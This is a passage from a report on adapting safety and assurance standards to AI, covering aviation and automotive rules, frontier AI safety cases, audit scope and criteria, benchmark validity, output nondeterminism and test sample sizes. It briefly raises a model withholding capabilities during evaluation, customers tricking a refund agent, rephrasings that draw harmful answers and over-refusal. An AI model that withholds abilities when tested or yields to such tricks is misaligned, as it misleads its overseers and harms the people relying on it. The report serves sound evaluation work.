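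This restores some of the traceability. A reviewer can trace the wet-runway requirement to the images of wet runways and their test results, but not into the network. In its guidance, EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the network might do on new data than on the data the developer used. This is hard to provide, and EASA has funded research on practical ways to do it.

The committee has kept its first edition narrow. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. It excludes networks that keep learning in use and anything above Level C. A runway network that gives the pilot an extra cue might qualify, but one whose failure could cause a crash would not. The standard also excludes security and human factors.

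The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, is due in June 2027.

The FAA's concerns are another obstacle, even though it took part in the work. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it worries the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the trained network. It wants developers to set requirements for properties of the network, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and how completely the data cover the operating domain. This resembles the disagreement about whether to certify a company's procedures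 or its product. The FAA has a good point, because in DO-178C, traceability and coverage tied the process to the actual code. Without them, a careful process is weaker evidence, so tests of the finished network have to provide the missing evidence.

EASA has gone furthest towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends them to support AI first in the areas of aviation that the Act names and later in others. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would build the framework into the rules for particular areas. Meanwhile, EASA's guidance has allowed early applications, but only with supervised learning done before deployment, and not at Levels A or B.

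The guidance is advancing faster than the standard. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and concepts) and operations without a human present. The comment period closed in August. In September, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a summary of its AI work that lists research, guidance and proposed rules, but no approved product.

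The FAA has started with individual cases instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes meets the existing rules. The network only advises the pilot, so it is at Level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage. It also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so the engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's. This easy case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but a runway-finding network at a higher level would have neither advantage.

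### Road vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800, for carmakers. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less extensive agreement.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a pedestrian detector that misses a person in a carnival costume. This second kind of problem is more typical for AI. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 applies to the conventional parts and to the vehicle function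 as a whole.

The specification isn't limited to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, so it doesn't exclude reinforcement learning or even language models. But it doesn't set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for them. Each manufacturer writes an assurance argument for its own project. For the pedestrian detector, the argument might be that the network finds nearly all pedestrians in city traffic, that the test images represent city traffic, and that the radar detects most of the people the network misses. ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the evidence for these claims, including how to specify and check datasets, but the manufacturer has to decide what "nearly all" means. Two detectors with different miss rates could therefore both follow the specification, as with the two banks' chatbots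 under ISAE 3000.

Once the car is on the road, the manufacturer collects data from use, periodically re-evaluates the safety argument and follows a procedure for retraining and renewed approval. Medical-device regulators go further and approve some plans for changes in advance. Carmakers are still learning how to apply all this. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a report with examples started only in June 2026.

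### Functional safety in other industries

ISO and the IEC are preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440 for factories, power plants and railways, which can't use a document about cars. It is meant to accompany existing functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, and it builds on the 2024 report that listed the problems with verifying AI. That report only provides information, whereas DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as a set of requirements. According to BSI, the series will apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and will cover machine learning in particular detail.

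The 2024 report classifies uses of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function and by how far existing standards can handle the technology. At usage level A1, the AI can make decisions within the safety system. At level D, it is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function. The levels in between cover uses such as diagnosis or help during development. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing standards, but Class II technology only in part. For Class III, the existing methods don't work.

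In practice, this encourages engineers to keep AI away from the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a design for ships that take on hydrogen as fuel. The AI predicts how a leak will spread, so that the crew can act early. A conventional controller shuts down the refuelling when the gas gets concentrated enough to burn, whatever the AI predicts. That puts the AI at usage level D, where existing methods are sufficient. The design is a sensible way to make the ship safe, but it doesn't show that the AI is safe. It also needs a simple measurement that a conventional controller can act on, such as gas concentration, and no such measurement exists for whether a chatbot's medical advice is wrong.

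TS 22440 has not yet been published. Comments on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development and relied on the 2024 report instead.

### Narrow components and general-purpose models

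The four questions about a formal adaptation get better answers here than they did for accounting and certification.

| Document | Models it admits | Authority | Criteria for AI | Instructions on evidence | Conclusion about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised, frozen, up to Level C | Not yet published | Yes, in draft | Yes, in draft | Yes |
| EASA's rules | So far supervised, frozen, below Level B | Not yet adopted | Yes, in draft | Yes, in draft | Yes |
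| ISO/PAS 8800 | Any, in a vehicle's safety-related functions | Yes | Partly, since the manufacturer sets the thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Any, in or around safety functions | Not yet published | Yes, in draft | Yes, in draft | Yes |

ISO/PAS 8800 formally adapts an assurance standard to AI for components of road vehicles. However, ISO 26262 allows an assessor from another department of the same company, which accountants would not accept as assurance. In aviation, an outside authority makes the decision. Aviation will also have a formally adapted standard once ED-324 or EASA's rules are final, but neither will cover the functions whose failure is most dangerous.

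The claim that assurance standards have not been adapted to AI is much more accurate for general-purpose models. Keeping the weights frozen is easy, since a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between releases too. But developers train such models partly with reinforcement learning, which the first edition of ED-324 excludes. More importantly, the models have no bounded operating domain. Engineers can list the types of runway and weather that their test images must represent, but not everything that users might type into a chatbot. A carmaker could in principle use a language model in a safety function under ISO/PAS 8800, but it would have to find a convincing argument by itself, and that argument would cover only that function.

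The factory's crack detector has a single task and fixed weights, so it is much more like the runway network than the chatbot. If the parts are brake discs, the factory could follow the steps in ED-324 today, but it couldn't yet claim conformity with a published standard.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have tried to apply safety cases, another tool from safety engineering, to the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. John Rushby explains in a report for the research institute SRI that safety cases and similar arguments can in principle adapt to new technology faster than guidelines such as DO-178C, because the developer makes the argument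 for one particular system. This adaptability makes them attractive for AI.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the ability. As evidence, it might give biologists a week to get useful instructions out of the model and report that they failed. In a proper safety case, the developer must also argue that the biologists tried hard enough, that a longer attempt would not have succeeded, and that the model wasn't withholding information it could have provided. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. If the model does have the ability, the developer needs a different argument, for example that its safeguards will stop misuse.

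Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. wrote the most influential frameworks for safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute has published templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from the University of York, accepts that safety cases could help but argues that this work uses the name while leaving out much of the method.

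The York researchers' main complaint is about the timing of AI safety cases. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start to design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. The researchers contrast this with aerospace, where an engine is safe because of decisions throughout its development, and test results are only part of the evidence. For the biological weapons example, a fuller safety case would include what the developer did before the tests, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and what it would do about misuse discovered later.

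They also find that the AI versions lack a systematic list of hazards. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size, and who decides. Some arguments also have gaps. One template uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results establish it.

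The last gap in their account, and the most important for a standard, is that frontier AI developers have few regulations or industry standards from which to derive safety requirements, as developers in other industries do. AI developers have their own scales, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which determine what safeguards a model needs. The critique compares these to safety integrity levels, which are based on industry standards, but each AI developer writes its own scale and can change it.

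Proponents had already conceded some of this. Clymer and colleagues said that they deliberately focused on deployment, and that others could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what safety cases for frontier AI would look like. Hilton and colleagues published a list of open problems and discussed steps during development as well as deployment. In effect, they were all saying that the work was unfinished, which is fair for a field that started in 2024.

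AI developers can't predict what a model will do from its training plan in the way that aerospace engineers can predict from an engine's design how it will behave under load. Tests of the finished model therefore have to count for more in AI, but earlier evidence is still useful. If the biologists fail to get instructions from a model, it is easier to believe that the model lacks the knowledge when the developer can also show that it removed the relevant papers from the training data. A safety case should therefore start before deployment, as the York paper argues, even if design evidence will never be as strong for AI as for engines.

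Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The objection has some merit, since a team that has to argue for safety may stop looking for evidence once it has enough support. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision the company has already made. A partial remedy is to have an outsider try to refute the case.

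Safety cases for frontier AI settle one of the four questions, the object of assurance, because their conclusion concerns the AI system. They still lack a recognised issuer, shared criteria and settled instructions for evidence. A standard could supply the criteria, but Feakins and colleagues warn against turning particular arguments into fixed rules, because flexibility is the reason to use safety cases. ISO/PAS 8800 avoids this problem by specifying what an assurance argument must address and leaving the argument itself to the manufacturer. A similar standard for general-purpose models would also have to set some common thresholds so that users could compare models that had passed.

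### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are the international framework for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. A manufacturer states which security functions its product has, and an independent laboratory examines them to a chosen depth. The general catalogue of requirements, last revised in 2022, has no section on trained models. A laboratory could certify a chatbot's login and activity log today, but the certificate would cover resistance to prompt injection only if someone had written a requirement for it. The framework allows such requirements to be added through protection profiles, which set shared requirements for one type of product. A profile for chatbots would still have to specify how many attacks to try and how many may succeed.

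## Stating what is assured and against which criteria

Anyone who drafts an assurance standard for AI has to decide what auditors will assess and against which criteria. Safety engineers can usually take both from the component's job, such as detecting runways or pedestrians. A general-purpose model has no such job until someone builds a product on it, so the drafter has more to decide.

A hypothetical refund agent makes the choices easier to compare. An online retailer uses this AI agent to handle 200,000 customer service cases a month. The agent runs on a general-purpose model that the retailer rents from another company. The retailer wrote the agent's standing instructions and gave it two tools, one for looking up orders and one for paying refunds. The agent can refund up to $500 without approval, and the payment tool rejects larger amounts. The retailer wants insurance against the agent's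 mistakes. It tells the insurer that the agent is reliable, and the insurer asks for an independent report.

### Choosing between the model, the system, its use and the company

The auditor could examine the rented model by itself. Many other companies may build on the same model, so one audit could find a flaw that affects them all. The developer also holds the weights and training records, which the retailer can't provide. But the developer has never seen the retailer's refund policy, and even thorough tests of the model alone can't show how often the agent pays refunds that the policy forbids.

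If the auditor examines the AI system instead, the tests include the instructions, tools and filters, so they cover what customers use. The auditor can also consider safeguards outside the model, such as the payment tool's limit, which would block a $5,000 payment even if a customer persuaded the model to make it. However, the conclusion applies to only one configuration, which the retailer can change in an afternoon.

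An audit of the system's use in one setting also covers the system's purpose, which affects how much error is tolerable, and the people around it. If an employee checks all refunds above $200 every evening and cancels the wrong ones in time, the retailer loses less than a test of the system alone would suggest. The drawback is that every use needs its own audit.

In the Journal of Accountancy, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects audits of functionality to be more likely at developers, while audits at companies that use AI may focus more on governance. She adds that the field is still emerging. That division would leave a gap for the refund agent, because the developer can't test the refunds and the retailer's governance documents don't show how many wrong refunds the agent pays.

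*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, recommends that audits of frontier AI developers cover the whole company, which is the widest choice of scope. Auditors would combine evidence about a developer's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is much narrower and covers only procedures. An auditor who accounts for all of a developer's computing power, for example, might find a large unannounced training run.

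### How an accurate audit of a part can mislead

Brundage and his co-authors prefer audits that cover the whole company because an auditor can be right about one part of it and still mislead readers about the risk. They call this an abstraction error.

An auditor may examine only a developer's best-behaved system. Besides its public chatbot, a developer may have research models, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions. A favourable report on the chatbot can be accurate while a riskier system goes unexamined. AIUC-1 clients can leave systems out of the audit, so the retailer could omit a call-centre version of its agent that has no $500 limit. The IAASB's sustainability guidance addresses this problem by saying that if a company wants assurance on only some of its environmental programmes, the practitioner may need to consider whether it is leaving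 out more significant programmes with worse results. An AI standard could adopt nearly the same wording.

Safe components can also form an unsafe system. Suppose the order tool lets the refund agent tell customers what they recently bought, and the retailer adds a tool that sends refunds to a new bank card for customers whose old card has expired. Each tool seems harmless. Together, they might let a thief who knows a customer's email address find out what the customer bought and have the agent refund it to the thief's card. An auditor who tested the tools one at a time would miss this. A test of the model alone may also be too pessimistic because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low.

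Security can be strong around the product and weak around the model's weights. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the weights sit on a poorly guarded internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's filters. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor who examined only the public service could correctly report that its security was good. (The paper also lists configuration drift, in which the system changes and the audit results no longer match it.)

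These errors are good reasons to distrust broad conclusions from narrow audits, but they don't show that every audit should cover a whole company. ISAE 3000 requires an identifiable subject matter that practitioners can measure consistently. The number of wrong refunds meets this requirement much more easily than a developer's overall risk does. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop a standard way to combine different kinds of evidence into an assessment of the whole company. They also accept audits of single components if the auditor relates the conclusions to the rest of the company.

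A standard could let the object of assurance depend on the decision the reader has to make. The insurer needs a conclusion about the refund agent as the retailer uses it, and the protection of the model's weights would barely affect the insurer's losses. A government that worries about stolen models needs an audit of the developer. In both cases, the standard should require the report to name the object exactly and to list related systems that the auditor didn't examine.

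### Testing "fair", "explainable" and "safe" as criteria

ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria to have five characteristics. A criterion for the refund agent could fail on any of them.

| Characteristic | What the IAASB requires | How a criterion for the refund agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users make decisions | It measures how politely the agent writes, which doesn't affect the insurer's losses |
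| Completeness | The result omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | It covers honest customers and ignores fraudsters |
| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | It asks for "appropriate" refunds, and each auditor has a different idea of what is appropriate |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | The retailer picks the test cases after seeing which ones the agent handles well |
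| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | It gives a score of 83 on a scale that only the developer can interpret |

ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, describes reliability as consistency between similarly qualified practitioners. The condition that practitioners be similarly qualified matters for AI, because one auditor may be an accountant and the next a machine learning engineer.

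The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Much of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI is vague in this way. In July 2025, CPA Canada and the AICPA published *Closing the AI trust gap*, a joint paper on accountants' role in AI assurance. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the paper names the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles. People often expect trustworthy AI to be explainable, interpretable and fair, but without suitable criteria, a conclusion about these qualities is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding.

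The joint paper suggests that the company responsible for the AI, or whoever commissions the engagement, could select the criteria. The commissioning party would then make sure the criteria suit its purposes. This works well if the insurer commissions the report on the refund agent, but if the retailer commissions it, the retailer both chooses and approves the criteria. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria, so a standard could require the insurer to agree to them.

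"Fair" fails on reliability because it has several reasonable definitions that can conflict. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger customers ask for refunds, and 800 of the older customers and 600 of the younger ones are eligible under the policy. An agent that follows the policy perfectly approves 80% and 60% of the requests. One auditor might define fairness as approving every eligible request and pass the agent. Another might use the impact ratio from New York's hiring audits, which is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and fail the agent for missing a minimum of 0.8. The agent could reach that minimum only by refusing eligible older customers or paying ineligible younger ones. The standard therefore has to specify a definition. If it leaves the choice to the retailer, and the retailer chooses after seeing the figures, the criterion also fails on neutrality.

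"Explainable" is hard to turn into a criterion because different people need different explanations. A customer wants a reason she can dispute, while an engineer wants to know which inputs changed the agent's decision. A language model can also produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. A usable criterion might require the agent to cite a clause of the refund policy for every refusal, and a human reviewer to agree in 98% of cases that the clause justifies the refusal. Two auditors could apply this criterion and get similar results. It would help the customer but give the engineer little insight into how the model works.

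Researchers have measured how much safety results depend on the definition of "safe". A safety benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a method of scoring the answers, usually with another AI model as the judge. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that all draw on the usage policies of major AI providers, and scored 13 open-source models' answers to each set of prompts with all five methods. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method rated about 97% of the answers unsafe, while another method rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first method counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, and the second counts only answers with specific harmful details.

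The 97% comes from an unusually crude method, which the researchers left out of their later comparisons. The other four methods still gave results from 12% to 45% on those prompts. The choice of method also affected the models' rankings. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the prompts and scoring. A standard that requires a model to give "fewer than 20% unsafe answers" therefore has to specify the prompts, the judge, the judge's instructions and the cut-off. Methods with strict thresholds and explicit instructions gave steadier results across different prompts.

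### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Two auditors can agree on a test result even if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports claims about the quality the test is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam full of long, difficult sentences has low construct validity if good mathematicians fail because they read slowly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. An auditor who uses a published benchmark therefore can't assume that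 anyone has shown it measures what its name suggests.

A model can score better on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, without becoming less biased. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that simply reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings on BBQ accuracy were more similar to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

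Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently. For bias and for refusing harmful requests, the correlations between rankings were frequently close to zero or negative. The researchers point out that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so two benchmarks can measure different parts of safety and both be valid. But an auditor can't use one of them to support a conclusion about safety in general.

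Some concepts seem more ready for a standard than others. In an exploratory analysis, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models similarly for help with fraud and for adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. Whether a response violates privacy probably depends more on context than whether it helps with fraud. A drafter could begin with fraud and adult content, and ask for more evidence that benchmarks are valid for the other three before adding them.

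### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even a valid test gives only a number, and someone has to decide what number is good enough to pass. Aviation and IEC 61508 have target failure rates, but general-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent. State laws and EU rules may supply some criteria, but for now auditors mostly have to rely on criteria that developers have written themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors judge a developer against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Where regulation sets no limit, a developer with a lenient policy could pass more easily than one with a strict policy. The paper would also let auditors define their own metrics and criteria. That would reduce the developer's influence, but readers still couldn't compare two reports that used different criteria, as with the two banks' chatbots.

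*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends applying established risk management principles and using better probabilistic metrics. The usual benchmark score is the share of chosen prompts on which a model fails. To estimate a risk, the auditor also needs to know how often such prompts occur in real use and how much harm each failure causes.

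This information is available for the refund agent. If the retailer and the insurer can tolerate losses of up to $100,000 a month, and every wrong refund is for the maximum of $500, the agent can pay 200 wrong refunds a month. With 200,000 cases a month, the threshold is 1 wrong refund per 1,000 cases. Engineers derive the required reliability of a safety valve in a similar way.

This method needs a harm that people can count and a loss that they have agreed to bear. It works less well for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, because nobody has a good estimate of how often that would happen and the people at risk have no contract with the developer. A technical committee can specify how to measure the model's ability to help, but the acceptable level of risk is a political decision. Without that decision, a standard can still support a report on what the model can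 do, but not a conclusion that the model is acceptably safe.

### Turning "the agent is reliable" into a testable claim

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to define precisely what they measure, state what they exclude and measure its components separately. The same advice helps with the retailer's claim that its agent is "reliable", which could mean that the agent is available at night, gives correct answers or follows the refund policy. The insurer cares most about money, so the auditor and the two companies might agree to the claim that the refund agent, in the stated configuration and over the stated mix of cases, pays unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases.

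Each term needs a definition.

| Term | Possible definition |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The listed version of the model, instructions, tools, filters, data sources and settings |
| Case | Everything one customer writes about one order until the agent closes the matter |
| Unauthorised refund | A refund that the retailer's refund policy, as of a stated date, doesn't allow, given the information available to the agent |
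| Mix of cases | 80% questions about products and deliveries, 19% honest refund requests and 1% attempts to trick the agent |

The new claim meets the five characteristics much better. It is relevant to the insurer's decision, and the insurer can understand it. To check reliability, two reviewers could classify the same cases separately and compare their answers. To protect neutrality, the auditor could take the mix of cases from the retailer's records instead of letting the retailer choose it. The auditor still has to decide how many cases to test, which depends partly on how much the agent's answers vary.

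The choice of denominator affects how the result looks. With this mix, 40,000 of the month's cases involve a refund request. If the agent pays 30,000 refunds and 199 of them are unauthorised, it meets the threshold because fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all cases involve an unauthorised refund. But about 1 in 150 of the refunds it pays is unauthorised. The report should give both figures, because a hurried reader could easily mistake the first for the second.

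The mix of cases matters even more. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake with ordinary customers but pays out on 9% of attempts to trick it. With 2,000 attempts a month, it pays 180 unauthorised refunds, or 0.9 per 1,000 cases, and passes. If word spreads and attempts rise to 10,000 in the same total of 200,000 cases, it pays 900, or 4.5 per 1,000. The agent hasn't changed, but the insurer could now lose up to $450,000 a month. A separate threshold for attempted tricks would reveal this weakness before fraudsters found it.

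The claim also omits wrongly refused refunds, so an agent that refused every request would meet the threshold. Desai and colleagues found a similar trade-off in general-purpose models. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones in tests. The insurer may not mind wrongful refusals, but customers and a regulator would. A report for them needs a second criterion, for example that the agent refuses fewer than 1 in 100 eligible requests.

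Other omissions are harder to fix by adding a number. A customer who sends a convincing fake photo of a broken lamp may get a refund that the policy allows on the available information, so the loss doesn't count as unauthorised. The agent could reveal another customer's address or give wrong advice about a warranty without paying anyone. Its mistakes could fall mostly on customers who write poor English. The refund policy itself might break consumer law, and an agent that followed it perfectly would then break the law in every affected case.

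The insurer can get a useful report without the retailer paying for tests of all this. Under ISAE 3000, the report can cover unauthorised refunds alone, but its conclusion shouldn't use the word "reliable", and the retailer shouldn't advertise the agent as independently assured to be reliable.

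## Gathering evidence when the system's answers vary

The retailer and its insurer want to know whether the refund agent pays unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. An auditor can run cases through the agent and count the unauthorised refunds. But the agent may refuse a request in one run and pay the refund in the next, even when nothing has changed, so one run of a case shows little about how the agent usually handles it.

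### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the refund agent's model gives "refuse" a probability of 97% and "approve" 3% for a doubtful request, about 3 in 100 identical requests will end in a payment.

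A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the agent should refuse the doubtful request every time. In practice the output can still vary. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. The answers all began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

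The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Such differences are tiny in a real model, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Everything after that token may then differ too.

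The order of the additions changes because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and its chips split up the sums differently depending on the batch size. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on the same data and got identical results each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

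The company fixed this by rewriting the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched. The fix slows the system, however. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds without the fix and 55 seconds with it, which the researchers reduced to 42 by improving one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the method the same month.

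### What repeatable answers are worth to an auditor

If the agent's output is repeatable, a second auditor can repeat the first auditor's test and expect exactly the same refunds. Any difference means that someone changed the system or kept bad records. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for reproducible procedures wherever feasible, partly for this reason. The retailer rents the model, so it can't make the output repeatable on its own; the developer would have to run the slower software. The auditor would also have to save the order tool's replies, because orders change from day to day.

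Getting the same output on every run doesn't show how a system will handle inputs that nobody tried. An agent that refuses the claim "my lamp arrived broken" on every run may still pay for "the lamp came smashged". Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording matters in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They asked Phi-4, a small open-weight model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated that it would give a harmful answer less than once in a million tries. Another AI model then rephrased the question in 25 ways without trying to attack Phi-4. For the worst rephrasing, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 19%.

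Testing at a temperature of zero can also miss failures that customers will see if the product runs at a higher temperature. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. At a temperature of zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With ordinary randomness and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the models that the single answers did not show. An auditor should therefore test with the product's settings and rely on repeatability only to check their own work.

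### How many cases to test

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent cases and finds no unauthorised refund. If the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

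This is just enough for the insurer, but it still allows up to 200 wrong refunds a month. If the insurer wanted a bound of 1 in a million, or one wrong refund every five months, the auditor would need about 3 million clean cases, which is 15 months of the retailer's traffic.

A test that allows no failures can reject good agents. An agent that pays a wrong refund in 1 of 5,000 cases has a fifth of the error rate the insurer allows, but it has only a 55% chance of passing a 3,000-case test. The auditor can make this less likely by testing more cases and allowing some failures.

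| Unauthorised refunds found | Cases needed to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 4 | About 9,150 |

With 10,000 cases and a limit of four wrong refunds, the same good agent passes about 95% of the time, while an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 still passes less than 5% of the time. The auditor has to choose the plan before the test. Otherwise the retailer could commission 20 separate tests of 3,000 cases and show the insurer only the best one. The agent with the 1 in 1,000 error rate would have a 64% chance of at least one test with no wrong refunds.

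The overall result is also weak evidence about small groups of cases. Only 1% of the retailer's cases are attempts to trick the agent, so 3,000 cases drawn at random contain about 30 of them. If the agent pays out on none of them, the auditor can conclude only that it pays out on fewer than about 10% of such attempts. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 300 attempts with no payouts and should sample them separately.

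The formula also assumes independent trials, and test designers often break this assumption to save work. They might write 300 scenarios and run each one ten times, for 3,000 runs in total, but an agent that handles a scenario correctly the first time will probably do so the other nine times. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Their correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%, which would mean up to 1,100 wrong refunds a month.

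A test without failures doesn't show whether failures cluster in particular scenarios, so the auditor can't use it to calculate the correlation. An earlier test with some failures might provide an estimate. Without one, the cautious choice is to count only the 300 scenarios, which gives a bound of 1%.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has started to bring this kind of statistics into AI evaluation. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a February 2026 publication, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running each question more times gives a precise figure for the fixed set. Uncertainty about the wider population also depends on which questions were included in the test, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. An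 insurer needs the population figure because it cares about future customers.

NIST also uses a statistical model to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they answered each question more consistently, but their results varied more from question to question. An auditor testing the table task should therefore spend the budget on new questions, while repeated runs are more informative for the logic task.

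### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

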